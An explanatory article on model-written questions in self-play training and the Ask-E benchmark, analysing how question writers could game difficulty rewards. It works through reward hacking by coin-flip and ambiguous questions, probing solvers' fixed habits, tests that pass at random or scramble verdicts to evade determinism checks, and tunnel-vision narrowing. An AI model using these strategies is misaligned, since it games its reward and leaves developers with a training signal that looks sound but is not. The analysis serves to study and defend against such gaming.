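# Random and ambiguous questions in model-written tests: how they meet a difficulty target without skill

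## How models are rewarded for writing questions at a set difficulty

Language models get better at mathematics and programming largely by attempting problems. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and the training algorithm makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. A benchmark is also a set of problems, scored by how many a model gets right. Training and benchmarks both need problems of a suitable difficulty. A problem that every model solves, or that no model solves, does not separate strong models from weak ones.

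Suitable problems for testing and training language models are becoming harder to find. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *ASK-E* that researchers who want to challenge current models have to recruit competition champions, professors and research mathematicians. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Absolute Zero* that building large expert-written problem sets for training may soon become unsustainable. Both groups therefore have a language model write the problems.

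Most work of this kind is *self-play*, training in which a question writer and a solver, often the same model in two roles, improve against each other. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it in *R-Zero*, starting from a single model and no human-written problems, and report a gain of 6.49 points on math benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters. Ask-E, which Pratt and colleagues built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is both a training environment and a benchmark that tests how well models write questions. Its premise is that a model must have ability beyond a given level of difficulty to write questions consistently at that level.

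The *question writer*, also called the asker, questioner, challenger or proposer, is the model that generates the questions. A *solver* is a model whose answers to those questions determine the writer's reward. The *answer key* is the answer a solver must match to be marked correct. It may come from another model, a majority vote, a document or the output of executed code. The *solve rate* is the share of a solver's attempts that match the key. A *difficulty reward* is a reward to the question writer that depends on the solve rate and peaks at an intermediate value.

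In most of machine learning, a model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, where they remark that pre-trained models are calibrated well enough for their own confidence to serve as a training signal. Pratt and colleagues instead call a question calibrated when it hits its target difficulty. Their test for this, the *calibration criterion*, is that exactly one of two solvers gets the question right, and it involves no stated probabilities.

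### One session of Ask-E

The benchmark has a pool of 20 solvers: 17 open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and three of Google's closed Gemini Flash models. Each session starts with two models chosen from this pool, called the *boundary solvers*. The two generally differ in ability, and the gap between them defines the question's target difficulty. The 20 solvers make 190 pairs, and each question writer is tested on every pair ten times, for a total of 1,900 sessions per writer.

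In each of the four probing rounds that follow, the writer poses one question to both solvers and receives each solver's final answer with a short summary of how the solver reached it. The writer can see the whole session history, but the solvers see only the current question and have no information about earlier rounds or the writer's task. Each of the writer's replies has a private section for reasoning, a private draft in which it works through the solution to a candidate question, and the question itself, which is the only part the solvers receive. Under the instructions, the question must have a single unambiguous answer, and the writer must draft another if the first has several valid answers or depends on unstated assumptions. However, the scoring depends only on the answers and doesn't check the question's wording.

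After the fourth round the writer produces its final question, which may repeat one of the probes, and its part in the session ends. Both boundary solvers answer. So does a separate model, the *cross-check solver*, which supplies the answer key. In the benchmark this is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it has to give the same answer three times for the session to count. Software then compares the final answers, first by symbolic rules and then with a language model that catches mere differences of format, such as "1" against "x = 1". A session can end in five ways:

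- *Calibrated*: exactly one boundary solver matches the key.
- *Too easy*: both match it.
- *Too hard*: neither matches it.
- *No question*: the writer's last reply contains no readable question, for instance because it ran out of tokens.
- *Bad cross-check*: the three key answers disagree, so there is nothing to mark against.

The writer succeeds only if its question is calibrated. A solver that runs out of tokens before answering usually counts as wrong, which Pratt and colleagues accept as a sign that the question was too hard for it. They also accept either of the two solvers being the one that is right. Requiring it to be the stronger one would take a trusted outside ranking of the models, and a model that is stronger overall can still miss a question that a weaker one gets right.

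The reward uses two solvers because a single solver would constrain the writer from only one side. The writer could then meet the target without skill, with an arbitrarily easy question if the solver is meant to answer correctly or an impossibly hard one if it is meant to answer wrongly. Mathematicians, for example, know that proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is beyond them at present, even though they don't know what a proof would require. Pratt and colleagues argue that to place a question above one solver's ability and below another's, the writer must gauge how hard it is, which requires understanding the path to its solution. They conclude that no trivial question can meet a target bounded by two solvers. This assumes that the two solvers' results on a question differ because of its difficulty, which seems a fair assumption when the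 question has a definite answer that takes reasoning to reach.

Pratt and colleagues print in full a session in which the procedure works as intended. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the questions, and the boundary solvers are a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion. The first probe is to find the remainder when 2023 to the power 2023 is divided by 100, and both solvers correctly answer 67. The second is to find the tenth term of a recursively defined sequence, and both correctly answer 4181. The third is to count the strings of eight letters, drawn from A, B and C, that do not contain "AB". The larger model correctly answers 2584, but the smaller answers 1393. The fourth is to find the expected number of die rolls needed for two sixes in a row, and both answer 42.

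The writer infers from this record that the smaller model has trouble setting up counts with a forbidden pattern. The writer's final question is a variation on the third probe: how many strings of length 6 over the letters A, B, C and D do not contain "AB"? The smaller model answers 2397 and the larger one answers 2911.

The correct value is 2911, and a reader can check it. Let S(n) be the number of valid strings of length n. Any of the four letters can extend a valid string of length n − 1, except that B cannot follow an A. The valid strings of length n − 1 that end in A number S(n − 2), because an A can follow any valid string. Hence

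S(n) = 4·S(n − 1) − S(n − 2),

and from S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 4 the values run 15, 56, 209, 780, 2911.

Ask-E is meant to reward questions like this one. The answer is provable, the smaller model had already failed on a closely related problem, and the writer predicted in its private reasoning which solver would fail and why. A *capability gap* is a stable difference in skill that makes one solver succeed where another fails. One attempt per solver cannot establish that a difference is stable, but two misses on closely related problems, with correct answers to the other probes, are good evidence that it is.

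### Difficulty rewards in self-play

In Ask-E, each boundary solver makes one attempt at the final question. The self-play systems mostly give a single solver many attempts. A reward that peaks at an intermediate solve rate, where some attempts succeed and others fail, also discourages the writer from making questions that are too easy or too hard for that solver. The systems differ in how they shape the reward and, more importantly, in where they get the answer key.

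R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and trains them in turn, one to write questions and the other, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the answer key. The solve rate therefore measures how often the solver gives its most frequent answer. It cannot fall below one in ten, because at least one of the ten answers always matches the key.

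Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles and limits it to tasks about short Python programs, such as predicting a program's output from its code and input. The system runs the program to get the answer key. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system from Meta, gives the question writer a document from a large corpus. The writer composes a question and takes its answer from the document, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document.

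Chen and colleagues give their question writer only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The majority answer again serves as the answer key. For programming tasks, the writer instead supplies unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a correct program should pass.

When Pratt and colleagues use Ask-E for training, the question writer is a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and all twelve boundary solvers perform at or below its level on math benchmarks. Training uses three probing rounds, one fewer than the benchmark. The answer key is a single answer from the writer's current weights, which is meant to keep any stronger model's knowledge out of the reward.

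| System | Reward to the question writer (p = solve rate) | Highest at | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues | 1 − 2·abs(p − ½), less a penalty for repetition, never below 0 | p = ½ | Majority vote over the solver's own 10 answers |
| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 or p = 1 | The lowest p above 0 | Execution of the program |
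| SPICE, by Liu and colleagues | exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02), where V is the variance p(1 − p); −0.1 for an invalid question | p = ½ | A document that the solver does not see |
| Self-Questioning Language Models, by Chen and colleagues | 1 if some but not all answers match the key (for code, if the program passes some but not all tests), otherwise 0 | Any intermediate p | Majority vote; for code, the question writer's own unit tests |
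| Ask-E training, by Pratt and colleagues | +1.0 if calibrated, +0.2 if too easy, −0.2 if too hard | Exactly one of two solvers right | One answer from the question writer's own weights |

These formulas favor different solve rates. Before the repetition penalty, the R-Zero reward peaks at 1 for a solve rate of 50%, falls to 0.6 at 30% or 70%, and is zero for full agreement. The SPICE reward stays high over a much wider range. A solve rate of 20% has a variance of 0.16 and still earns about 0.67. Absolute Zero favors questions that are rarely solved, so one correct answer in ten earns 0.9, while five in ten earns 0.5.

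Chen and colleagues treat all intermediate rates alike. Their formula needs a small correction because, as printed, it withholds the reward from a question as too difficult only when no answer matches the majority answer, which cannot happen. Their description of the experiments makes clear that they meant a question to count as too difficult when all the sampled answers differ.

In Ask-E training, a question that is too easy earns more reward than one that is too hard. Pratt and colleagues found this helpful, and suggest it may be because unclear questions tend to come out as too hard. The question-writing model also loses 0.05 for each reply that lacks the required format, and it can earn a bonus for questions unlike its earlier ones. The bonus scales with the main reward, so a question that is too hard gets none.

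The argument for a solve rate near one half rests on how the solver learns. In R-Zero and SPICE, the training algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the solver answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the question. If four are right, each right answer scores 0.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below it, so the algorithm reinforces the right answers and discourages the wrong ones. The variance of the solver's reward is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = ½. Liu and colleagues build this variance directly into their reward for the question writer. Zhao and colleagues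 also expect little or no learning signal at the two extremes, but their formula does not favor the exact middle.

Some experimental evidence supports aiming for middle difficulty, but it is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues train the solver only on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers match the majority. When they removed this filter, the math average of their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.07 to 47.35. The comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the filter also discards questions with very low agreement among the ten answers, which Huang and colleagues note are often ambiguous or ill-posed.

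There is clearer evidence that difficulty rewards change what the question writer produces. Liu and colleagues froze a solver early in training and gave it questions from successively later versions of the writer, and its solve rate fell from 55% to 35%. The more recent *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) combines features of both designs. It also uses self-generated training questions, but rewards the question writer for disagreement among several solvers.

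### The coin-flip worry

Every reward in the table depends on a pattern of answers, not directly on what produced the pattern. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare the question writer to a teacher who never works out the answer to an exam question and instead checks whether part of the class converged on one answer while the rest scattered. They say that producing such a pattern takes essentially the same skill as solving the question and checking the class against the solution.

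*Ask-E*, an earlier preprint of the paper by Pratt, Park and colleagues, gives as its first limitation that "degenerate strategies" could satisfy the calibration criterion without any real mathematical skill. Its example is a question with a random or ambiguous answer, such as a request that the solvers flip a coin. The answers would vary, but not because of a capability gap. The preprint's introduction lists a similar task, guessing a number between one and a million, among the problems that are too hard to be informative because every model fails. A coin flip has only two possible outcomes, so the models would no longer all fail.

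The phrase "random or ambiguous" covers different kinds of questions. A *coin-flip question* has a random or unknowable answer, so solvers can only guess. An *ambiguous question* has two or more defensible answers because its wording leaves something unstated. For example, the answer to "How many natural numbers are smaller than 10?" is 9 or 10, depending on whether zero counts as a natural number. Models may switch between readings of such a question. If each model instead gives the same answer consistently, but different models give different answers, the case is called a *convention split*.

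In the earlier preprint, the answer key was a single answer from one model. Pratt and colleagues wrote that they had not observed the degenerate behavior in practice, and suggested that addressing it might require several answer-key models that agree. They repeat the concern in the August 2026 version and report that, as a remedy, the benchmark requires three answers from the cross-check solver to match. They again report no degenerate behavior, but concede that subtler strategies of the same sort remain possible in principle. This remedy is narrower than the one they first suggested, because all three answers come from one model. It also does not apply to training, where the key is still a single answer.

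## How a coin flip or an ambiguous question earns the reward

The question "I flipped a coin. Which side came up?" has a true answer, but a solver can't work it out by reasoning. A request to flip a coin and report the result has no true answer, because the solver makes the result up. In both cases the model that supplies the answer key is also guessing, so a solver matches the key only by luck, and a match doesn't make its answer correct.

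Some coin-flip questions concern facts instead of chance events. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 50 unknowable multiple-choice questions as part of a test of how well models judge their own confidence. One question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models tended to state a confidence of 25%, the figure for a blind guess among four options, but they picked the right option far more often than that. A human volunteer scored 28%. Background knowledge presumably makes some options more likely than others, so a model can sometimes beat chance on a question whose answer it cannot know.

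Other questions are *under-specified*. For example, how many posts does a 30-metre fence have if there is a post every 3 metres? A straight fence with a post at each end has 11, and a fence that closes into a loop has 10. The arithmetic is trivial, so the answers mostly depend on which shape the solver assumes. If it assumes a straight fence on some attempts and a loop on others, its answers vary much as they would for a coin flip. The question looks like a fair test because an answer of 10 can also come from the common mistake of counting gaps instead of posts.

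A convention split can arise over the first quartile of the numbers 1 to 8, the value below which roughly a quarter of the data lie. Textbooks give rival rules for it:

- The median of the lower half (1, 2, 3, 4) is 2.5.
- The value at position (n + 1)/4, with n = 8, is the value at position 2.25. Interpolating between the second and third numbers gives 2.25.
- The value at position 1 + (n − 1)/4 is the value at position 2.75, which gives 2.75.

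Each of the three answers is correct under its own rule. Similarly, the count of natural numbers below 5 is 4 or 5, depending on whether zero is included. Both examples are constructed, and which solvers follow which convention is an open empirical question.

A question writer can produce a convention split without meaning to. It works out 2.5 by the rule it knows, so its private draft shows a single answer. Ask-E's instruction to draft another question if the first depends on unstated assumptions helps only if the writer notices the assumption. Whether a question is a convention split also depends on the solvers as well as the wording. The fence question is one for any two solvers if one always pictures a straight fence and the other always pictures a loop.

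### What a fair coin would earn

The payoffs in this part are calculations from the published reward rules, not results from any of the papers. Suppose that a question has k equally likely answers and that two solvers guess independently. Whatever the answer key is, each solver matches it with probability 1/k. One solver matches and the other misses with probability (1/k)(1 − 1/k), and this can happen in two ways, so

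P(exactly one solver matches) = 2·(1/k)·(1 − 1/k).

For a coin, k = 2 and the result is 50%. By the same reasoning, a coin question in Ask-E training comes out as calibrated half the time, too easy a quarter of the time and too hard a quarter of the time. Its average reward is ½ × 1.0 + ¼ × 0.2 − ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5, before any bonus or penalty.

| What the solvers guess | k | Chance that exactly one matches | Expected reward in Ask-E training |
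|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a coin | 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Rock, paper or scissors | 3 | 44.4% | 0.38 |
| Suit of a playing card | 4 | 37.5% | 0.28 |
| Roll of a die | 6 | 27.8% | 0.14 |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | 10 | 18% | 0.02 |
| Number from one to a million | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | −0.20 |

At these chances, a fair coin would produce a calibrated question more often than any of the five models in Pratt and colleagues' benchmark results, and a die would do so more often than the lowest two. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a calibrated question in 44.9% of its sessions, followed by Qwen3.5-27B at 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B at 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 25.2%.

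The coin's 50% is also the same for every pair of solvers, since ability doesn't affect the guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success varied widely between pairs. It was highest when a small model faced a large one and lowest when both were large, because the gap was then narrow and the question had to be very hard. A coin-flip question can also be written without information about the pair. Pratt and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without probing and tried each on all 190 pairs. Only 16.3% of the outcomes were calibrated, and 81.7% were too easy.

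The 50% figure assumes a single answer key. The current benchmark needs three matching ones, so a fair coin would score lower there.

In training, a writer of ordinary questions can beat the coin's expected reward of 0.5 if it hits the target often enough. If it hits the target in a fraction c of its sessions and misses only by making questions too easy, it earns c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c on average, which exceeds 0.5 once c is above 37.5%. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Pratt and colleagues trained, started from 27.2% on the benchmark. At that rate it would earn at most 0.42, so the coin would earn more early in training. The comparison is rough, because the training solvers are a smaller and weaker set than the benchmark's.

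The bonus for variety shrinks as a question comes to resemble its five nearest neighbours among the 5,000 most recent questions, so a writer that kept asking the same coin question would soon receive almost no bonus. To keep earning it, the writer would have to vary the wording or switch to cards, dice or lottery balls, and even these questions might resemble one another closely.

R-Zero's reward peaks when half of the solver's ten answers match their own majority. A fair coin rarely gives ten identical answers, and the possible results are:

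| Split of the ten answers | Probability | Solve rate p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 24.6% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 to 4 | 41.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 to 3 | 23.4% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8 to 2 | 8.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.0% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.2% | 1.0 | 0 |

The expected reward is about 0.75 before the penalty for repetition. Even a request to guess a number between one and a million would earn 0.2 if all ten answers differed.

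R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with three to seven matching answers, would keep a question answered by a fair coin flip 89% of the time. Training would then reward the solver for giving the majority answer. Enough of this training should give the solver a fixed preference for one side, and the question would then stop earning the reward.

The reward that Chen and colleagues use is even easier to earn, because the question writer gets it unless the answers all agree or all differ. Three or more coin flips cannot all differ, and N fair flips all agree with probability 2·(½)^N. With eight answers, that probability is less than 1%, so the question writer earns about 0.99 on average by asking for a coin flip.

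SPICE hides the source document from the solver, so a question can depend on a fact the solver cannot know. If a document mentions the colour of a kiosk in passing, a question about that colour has a definite and correct key, but the solver can only guess. If there are four options and the solver is right a quarter of the time, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and the reward is about 0.82, provided the system accepts the question as valid. With two options and a solve rate of one half, the reward reaches its maximum of 1.

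### How models answer when asked to choose at random

All of these figures assume that solvers guess evenly and independently, but recent measurements show that language models usually do not guess evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for random choices, 200 times each. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips, picked 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of replies.

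Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, does not fix this. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. On some of these tasks it favoured one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Ask-E samples its boundary solvers at 0.7, below the 1.0 used in these experiments, which should make a favoured answer even more frequent.

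Larger models do not seem to be better at generating random numbers either. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that large models such as GPT and Gemini were at least as deterministic and biased as smaller ones.

Much of the effect comes from instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow requests. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) measured this without sampling, by computing the probability a model assigns to each number as a complete answer. It then calculated the total variation distance from an even distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. In all 15 model pairs that allowed a comparison, the instruction-tuned version was further from even than its base version. When Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was asked for a number from 1 to 30, the distance rose from 0.135 in the base version to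 0.966 in the tuned one. The tuned model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:".

Ask-E's boundary solvers include that tuned Gemma model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studied the two Qwen models on the same range by comparing the scores each gives to the candidate numbers. For Qwen3-4B, 17 received 79% of the total score. For Qwen3-8B, 15 received 53% and 17 received 47%. These percentages are shares of the scores, not frequencies of free replies, and Huang and Liu note that changing the text before the answer can change the result.

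Whether a favourite helps the question writer depends on whether the two solvers share it. On small ranges they often do. Ansari tested tuned models under 33 combinations of model and prompt format, and found that 3 was the favourite from 1 to 5 in 30 of them and 7 was the favourite from 1 to 10 in 28. A request for a number from 1 to 10 would therefore tend to bring the same answer from both solvers. It would come out as too easy if the answer-key model also said 7, and as too hard if it did not. Above 10 the favourites diverge, and no number led in more than 42% of the combinations. Jang and colleagues found a similar spread when they asked six models for a number from 1 to 100:

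| Model | Favourite number | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |

Gemini 3 Flash is another of Ask-E's boundary solvers. GPT-5.4 came closest to choosing at random, giving 59 different numbers in 200 replies, but its answers were still not uniformly distributed.

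Models also differ in which side of a coin they favour. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss 50 times each. In English, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%. Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads 36%, 34% and 32% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails.

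The habits depend on the language of the prompt. GPT 5.1 was close to even in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to mostly heads in French. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a wider spread when models had to produce each output at a specified probability. In one condition, the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across five models.

Solvers don't reliably report how they chose an answer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined tests of social bias in which models had to choose between options and sometimes said they had picked at random. For the two models in its comparison, 65% to 98% of these answers were not random, depending on the dataset. An Ask-E solver might likewise write in its summary that it flipped a coin when it gives the same answer every time.

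### Opposite habits and the use of probing

Biased guessing changes the payoff, and a short calculation shows in which direction. Let a be the probability that one solver matches the key, and b the probability that the other does. If they answer independently, then

P(exactly one matches) = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½ − ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If either solver is exactly fair, the product is zero and the result is 50%, however biased the other solver is. It rises above 50% only if one solver matches the key more than half the time and the other less than half the time, and it reaches 100% when one always matches and the other never does. If both solvers have the same bias, the result is below 50%.

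The English coin tosses of Zheng and colleagues show how the chance that exactly one of two models matches the key varies by pair, though none of their models is a boundary solver in Ask-E. The chance would be only 36% for GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which both lean towards heads, and 62% for GPT 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which lean in opposite directions. It would be 84% for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 if Claude always answered tails.

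If a question has only two possible answers and the two solvers disagree, exactly one of them matches the key, so the question succeeds whichever answer the key gives. Asking for the count of natural numbers below 5 works this way, as long as all three models answer either 4 or 5. When more answers are possible, the key must also match one of the solvers' answers. If two solvers answer 2.5 and 2.75 for the first quartile, the question meets the calibration criterion when the key is either of those values, but if the key is 2.25, both solvers are wrong and the question counts as too hard. Similarly, if Gemini 3 Flash answers 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100 and the other solver always says 53, the question separates them only if the answer-key model's favourite is 42 or 53.

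In training, the writer can partly predict the key, because the key comes from its own current weights. Pratt and colleagues generate the key at a temperature of zero, so it is the model's most probable reply. The key to a quartile question is thus likely to follow the same rule that the writer used in its private draft. The question would then earn the reward whenever exactly one of the two solvers uses that rule.

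A question writer can learn the solvers' habits during the probing rounds. It could ask for the count of natural numbers below 5 in the first round and see that one solver answers 4 and the other 5. If it then repeated that question as its final one, two solvers with fixed habits would give the same answers again. Exactly one of them would match the key, and the session would count as calibrated. Probing does not help in this way with a fair coin, since one flip carries no information about the next.

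Probing could greatly raise the writer's success rate. Suppose the writer knows several two-answer questions of this sort, and any given pair of solvers has an even chance of differing on each one, independently of the others. The writer tries four of them as probes and repeats one that split the solvers. If none did, it asks a fifth. It fails only if the solvers agree on all five, which has a probability of (½)^5, or about 3%, so it would succeed about 97% of the time. Without probing, a single fixed question of this kind could split at most 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53%, and only if the 20 solvers divided evenly between the two answers.

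This strategy is inferred from two separate findings, and researchers have not observed it. Each model has stable habits that differ from those of other models, and Ask-E lets a writer see both solvers' answers and then repeat a question. The 97% figure is idealised because real solvers may share most conventions. Models from the same family might well share them, and six of the 20 boundary solvers in Ask-E's benchmark are Qwen3.5 or Qwen3 models with at most 9 billion parameters.

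The habits measured with random choices also may not fully carry over to Ask-E. Zheng and colleagues suppressed explicit reasoning and asked for only the choice, and Ansari switched off the reasoning mode of models that have one. Ask-E also switches it off where it can, but it still instructs the solvers to work through the problem before they answer. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about a fair coin, its replies were within 11 percentage points of an even split, compared with a gap of 35 points for the plain request. A solver that reasons may therefore be closer to a fair coin, and the reward closer to 50%.

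Reasoning may have less effect when solvers split over a convention. A solver that treats zero as a natural number can count carefully and get 5 every time.

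## When the question writer also writes the test

In most of the systems described so far, the question writer doesn't supply the answer key. In software tasks, the writer may also supply the test that decides whether an answer is correct. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, and they analyse in an appendix how its question writer could earn the best possible reward without teaching the solver anything.

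One model with 32 billion parameters acts as both writer and solver. As the writer, it explores a real code repository, plants a bug and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. It also supplies a test script and a parser that turns the script's output into a list of passed and failed tests. As the solver, it is given the faulty code and the tests that the writer removed or weakened, and must repair the code until every test passes.

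The system accepts a bug only if the test files already exist in the repository, the tests pass on the original code, and enough of them fail once the bug is in place. The writer therefore cannot supply its own test files, but it still writes the script and the parser.

### The best solve rate to aim for

The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug. If s is the share that succeed, the writer's reward is

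- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − (1 + α)·s otherwise, with α = 0.8.

For a valid bug, this is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8. A writer cannot safely aim for the lowest solve rate above zero, even though both formulas seem to favour it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and the writer then gets the penalty.

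Let p be the target solve rate, meaning the chance that any single attempt succeeds, and let G be the number of attempts. The number of successes k follows a binomial distribution, so the writer's expected reward is

R(p) = Σ C(G, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(G − k)·r(k/G), summed over k from 0 to G,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of G, and r is the reward above for a valid bug. Wei and colleagues plot this function for G = 8 and put its maximum at around 0.2.

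The exact maximum, which the paper does not give, takes only a few lines to work out. The third formula already equals −α at s = 1, so the only exception is at s = 0, where the reward is −α instead of 1. That is a loss of 1 + α, and it occurs with probability (1 − p)^G. Since s averages p,

R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)·[p + (1 − p)^G].

The reward is highest where the bracket is smallest. The bracket's derivative is 1 − G·(1 − p)^(G − 1), which is zero at

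p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)).

With eight attempts, the best target p* is 25.7%. The size of the penalty α does not affect p*. Absolute Zero also uses eight attempts and has the same p*. With 16 attempts p* falls to 17%, and with two it is exactly 50%.

| Target solve rate p | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Expected reward, Self-play SWE-RL | Expected reward, Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 | 0.29 |
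| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.002% | −0.35 | 0.25 |

A blind guess among four equally likely options is right 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that maximizes the average Self-play SWE-RL reward. A question that solvers could only guess at would earn its writer 0.3698 on average, against a maximum of 0.3702.

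Other difficulty rewards are also highest at a particular solve rate. Wei and colleagues show that a reward of the form s^a·(1 − s)^b peaks when s is near a/(a + b). In each case, the question writer earns the same reward however it reaches the target. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for self-play, makes the related criticism that a difficulty reward scores two tasks with the same solve rate alike, even though they can exercise different skills and differ in their value for training.

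### A test that passes at random

In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. Wei and colleagues argue that the writer has a dominant strategy if it can pose a problem with a solve rate of p* regardless of the solver's behaviour. A writer that controls the test can do this by supplying one that ignores the submitted repair and passes with probability p*. The solver then succeeds about 26% of the time, whether its repair is perfect or empty, and training cannot raise that figure.

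Such a problem would be poor training material, even though its solve rate would look suitable. At a solve rate of 26%, the variance of the solver's reward is about three quarters of its maximum, so the training algorithm would have plenty of successful and failed attempts to compare. But because success has nothing to do with what the solver wrote, the algorithm would reinforce whichever attempts happened to pass, and over many problems these updates would push the solver in no consistent direction.

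Running a test twice on the same repair and rejecting the test if its verdict changes does not rule out random verdicts, because the test can compute its verdict from the text of the submitted code by a fixed scrambling rule. The same code then always gets the same verdict, but different repairs get effectively random ones. This only requires the solver's attempts to differ from one another. Requiring the original, bug-free code to pass does not help either, because the test can check for that code and always pass it.

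Repeating the test shows that its result is stable, but not that the result depends on whether the repair works. A harmless change to the repair, such as an added comment, would be more informative because it changes the code's text but not what it does.

Wei and colleagues also consider a writer that has no control over the test. It could make the program itself fail at random, then obfuscate the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the cause. The solver's best response is to change nothing. They concede in a footnote that the writer's strategy is strong but not technically dominant. The writer's reward still depends on the solver, which could lower the solve rate by breaking the program further but has no incentive to do so. The strategy also depends on obfuscation that the solver cannot undo.

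They think such strategies are hard to rule out in theory as long as the writer can create arbitrary programs. But they add that, in practice, a writer unaware of its own training setup might never design such a strategy, even if it were superintelligent.

### A narrow difficulty in place of a random one

A writer with fewer options can still hold the solve rate at its target without asking random or ambiguous questions. Wei and colleagues call this the "tunnel-vision" strategy. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the writer can keep asking for products and lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. Every question has a definite answer, and the solver's mistakes reflect a real lack of skill. But the solver practises only one skill and eventually stops improving at it, while the writer keeps earning the highest reward.

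Another version chains several moderately hard tasks together and requires the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds at each task 80% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of six has a solve rate of 0.8^6, or 26%. If the solver improves to 90%, the writer can bring the rate back to 25% without any new ideas by lengthening the chain to thirteen tasks.

Checking the answer more carefully would not expose this strategy, because the answer key is correct. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed a similar drift where the checking was exact. Their writer receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and has to pose a simpler, related one in Lean, a formal language. Lean's compiler verifies every proof but does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. In the full system, a third model, the Guide, rates each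 new theorem for relevance and clarity. When they removed the Guide and rewarded the writer only on the solve rate, over 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions joined by "or", and the conclusions grew long and convoluted.

### What a determinism check excludes

In Absolute Zero, fixed rules compare the solver's answer with the result of running the writer's program. The writer therefore cannot create a test that passes at random, but it might be able to write a program whose output is random.

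To exclude random programs, Zhao and colleagues reject any program that returns different outputs on two runs with the same input. They chose two runs to save computation, but many random programs would pass this check. A program that returns heads or tails with equal probability passes half the time, and one that splits 90/10 between two outputs passes 82% of the time. They also exclude the easiest cases by banning a list of Python modules, including *random*, *time* and *hashlib*.

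The code Zhao and colleagues give for the check calls the function twice in a single run of Python, so it would miss values that stay fixed during a run but can change between runs, such as the order in which Python lists a set of words.

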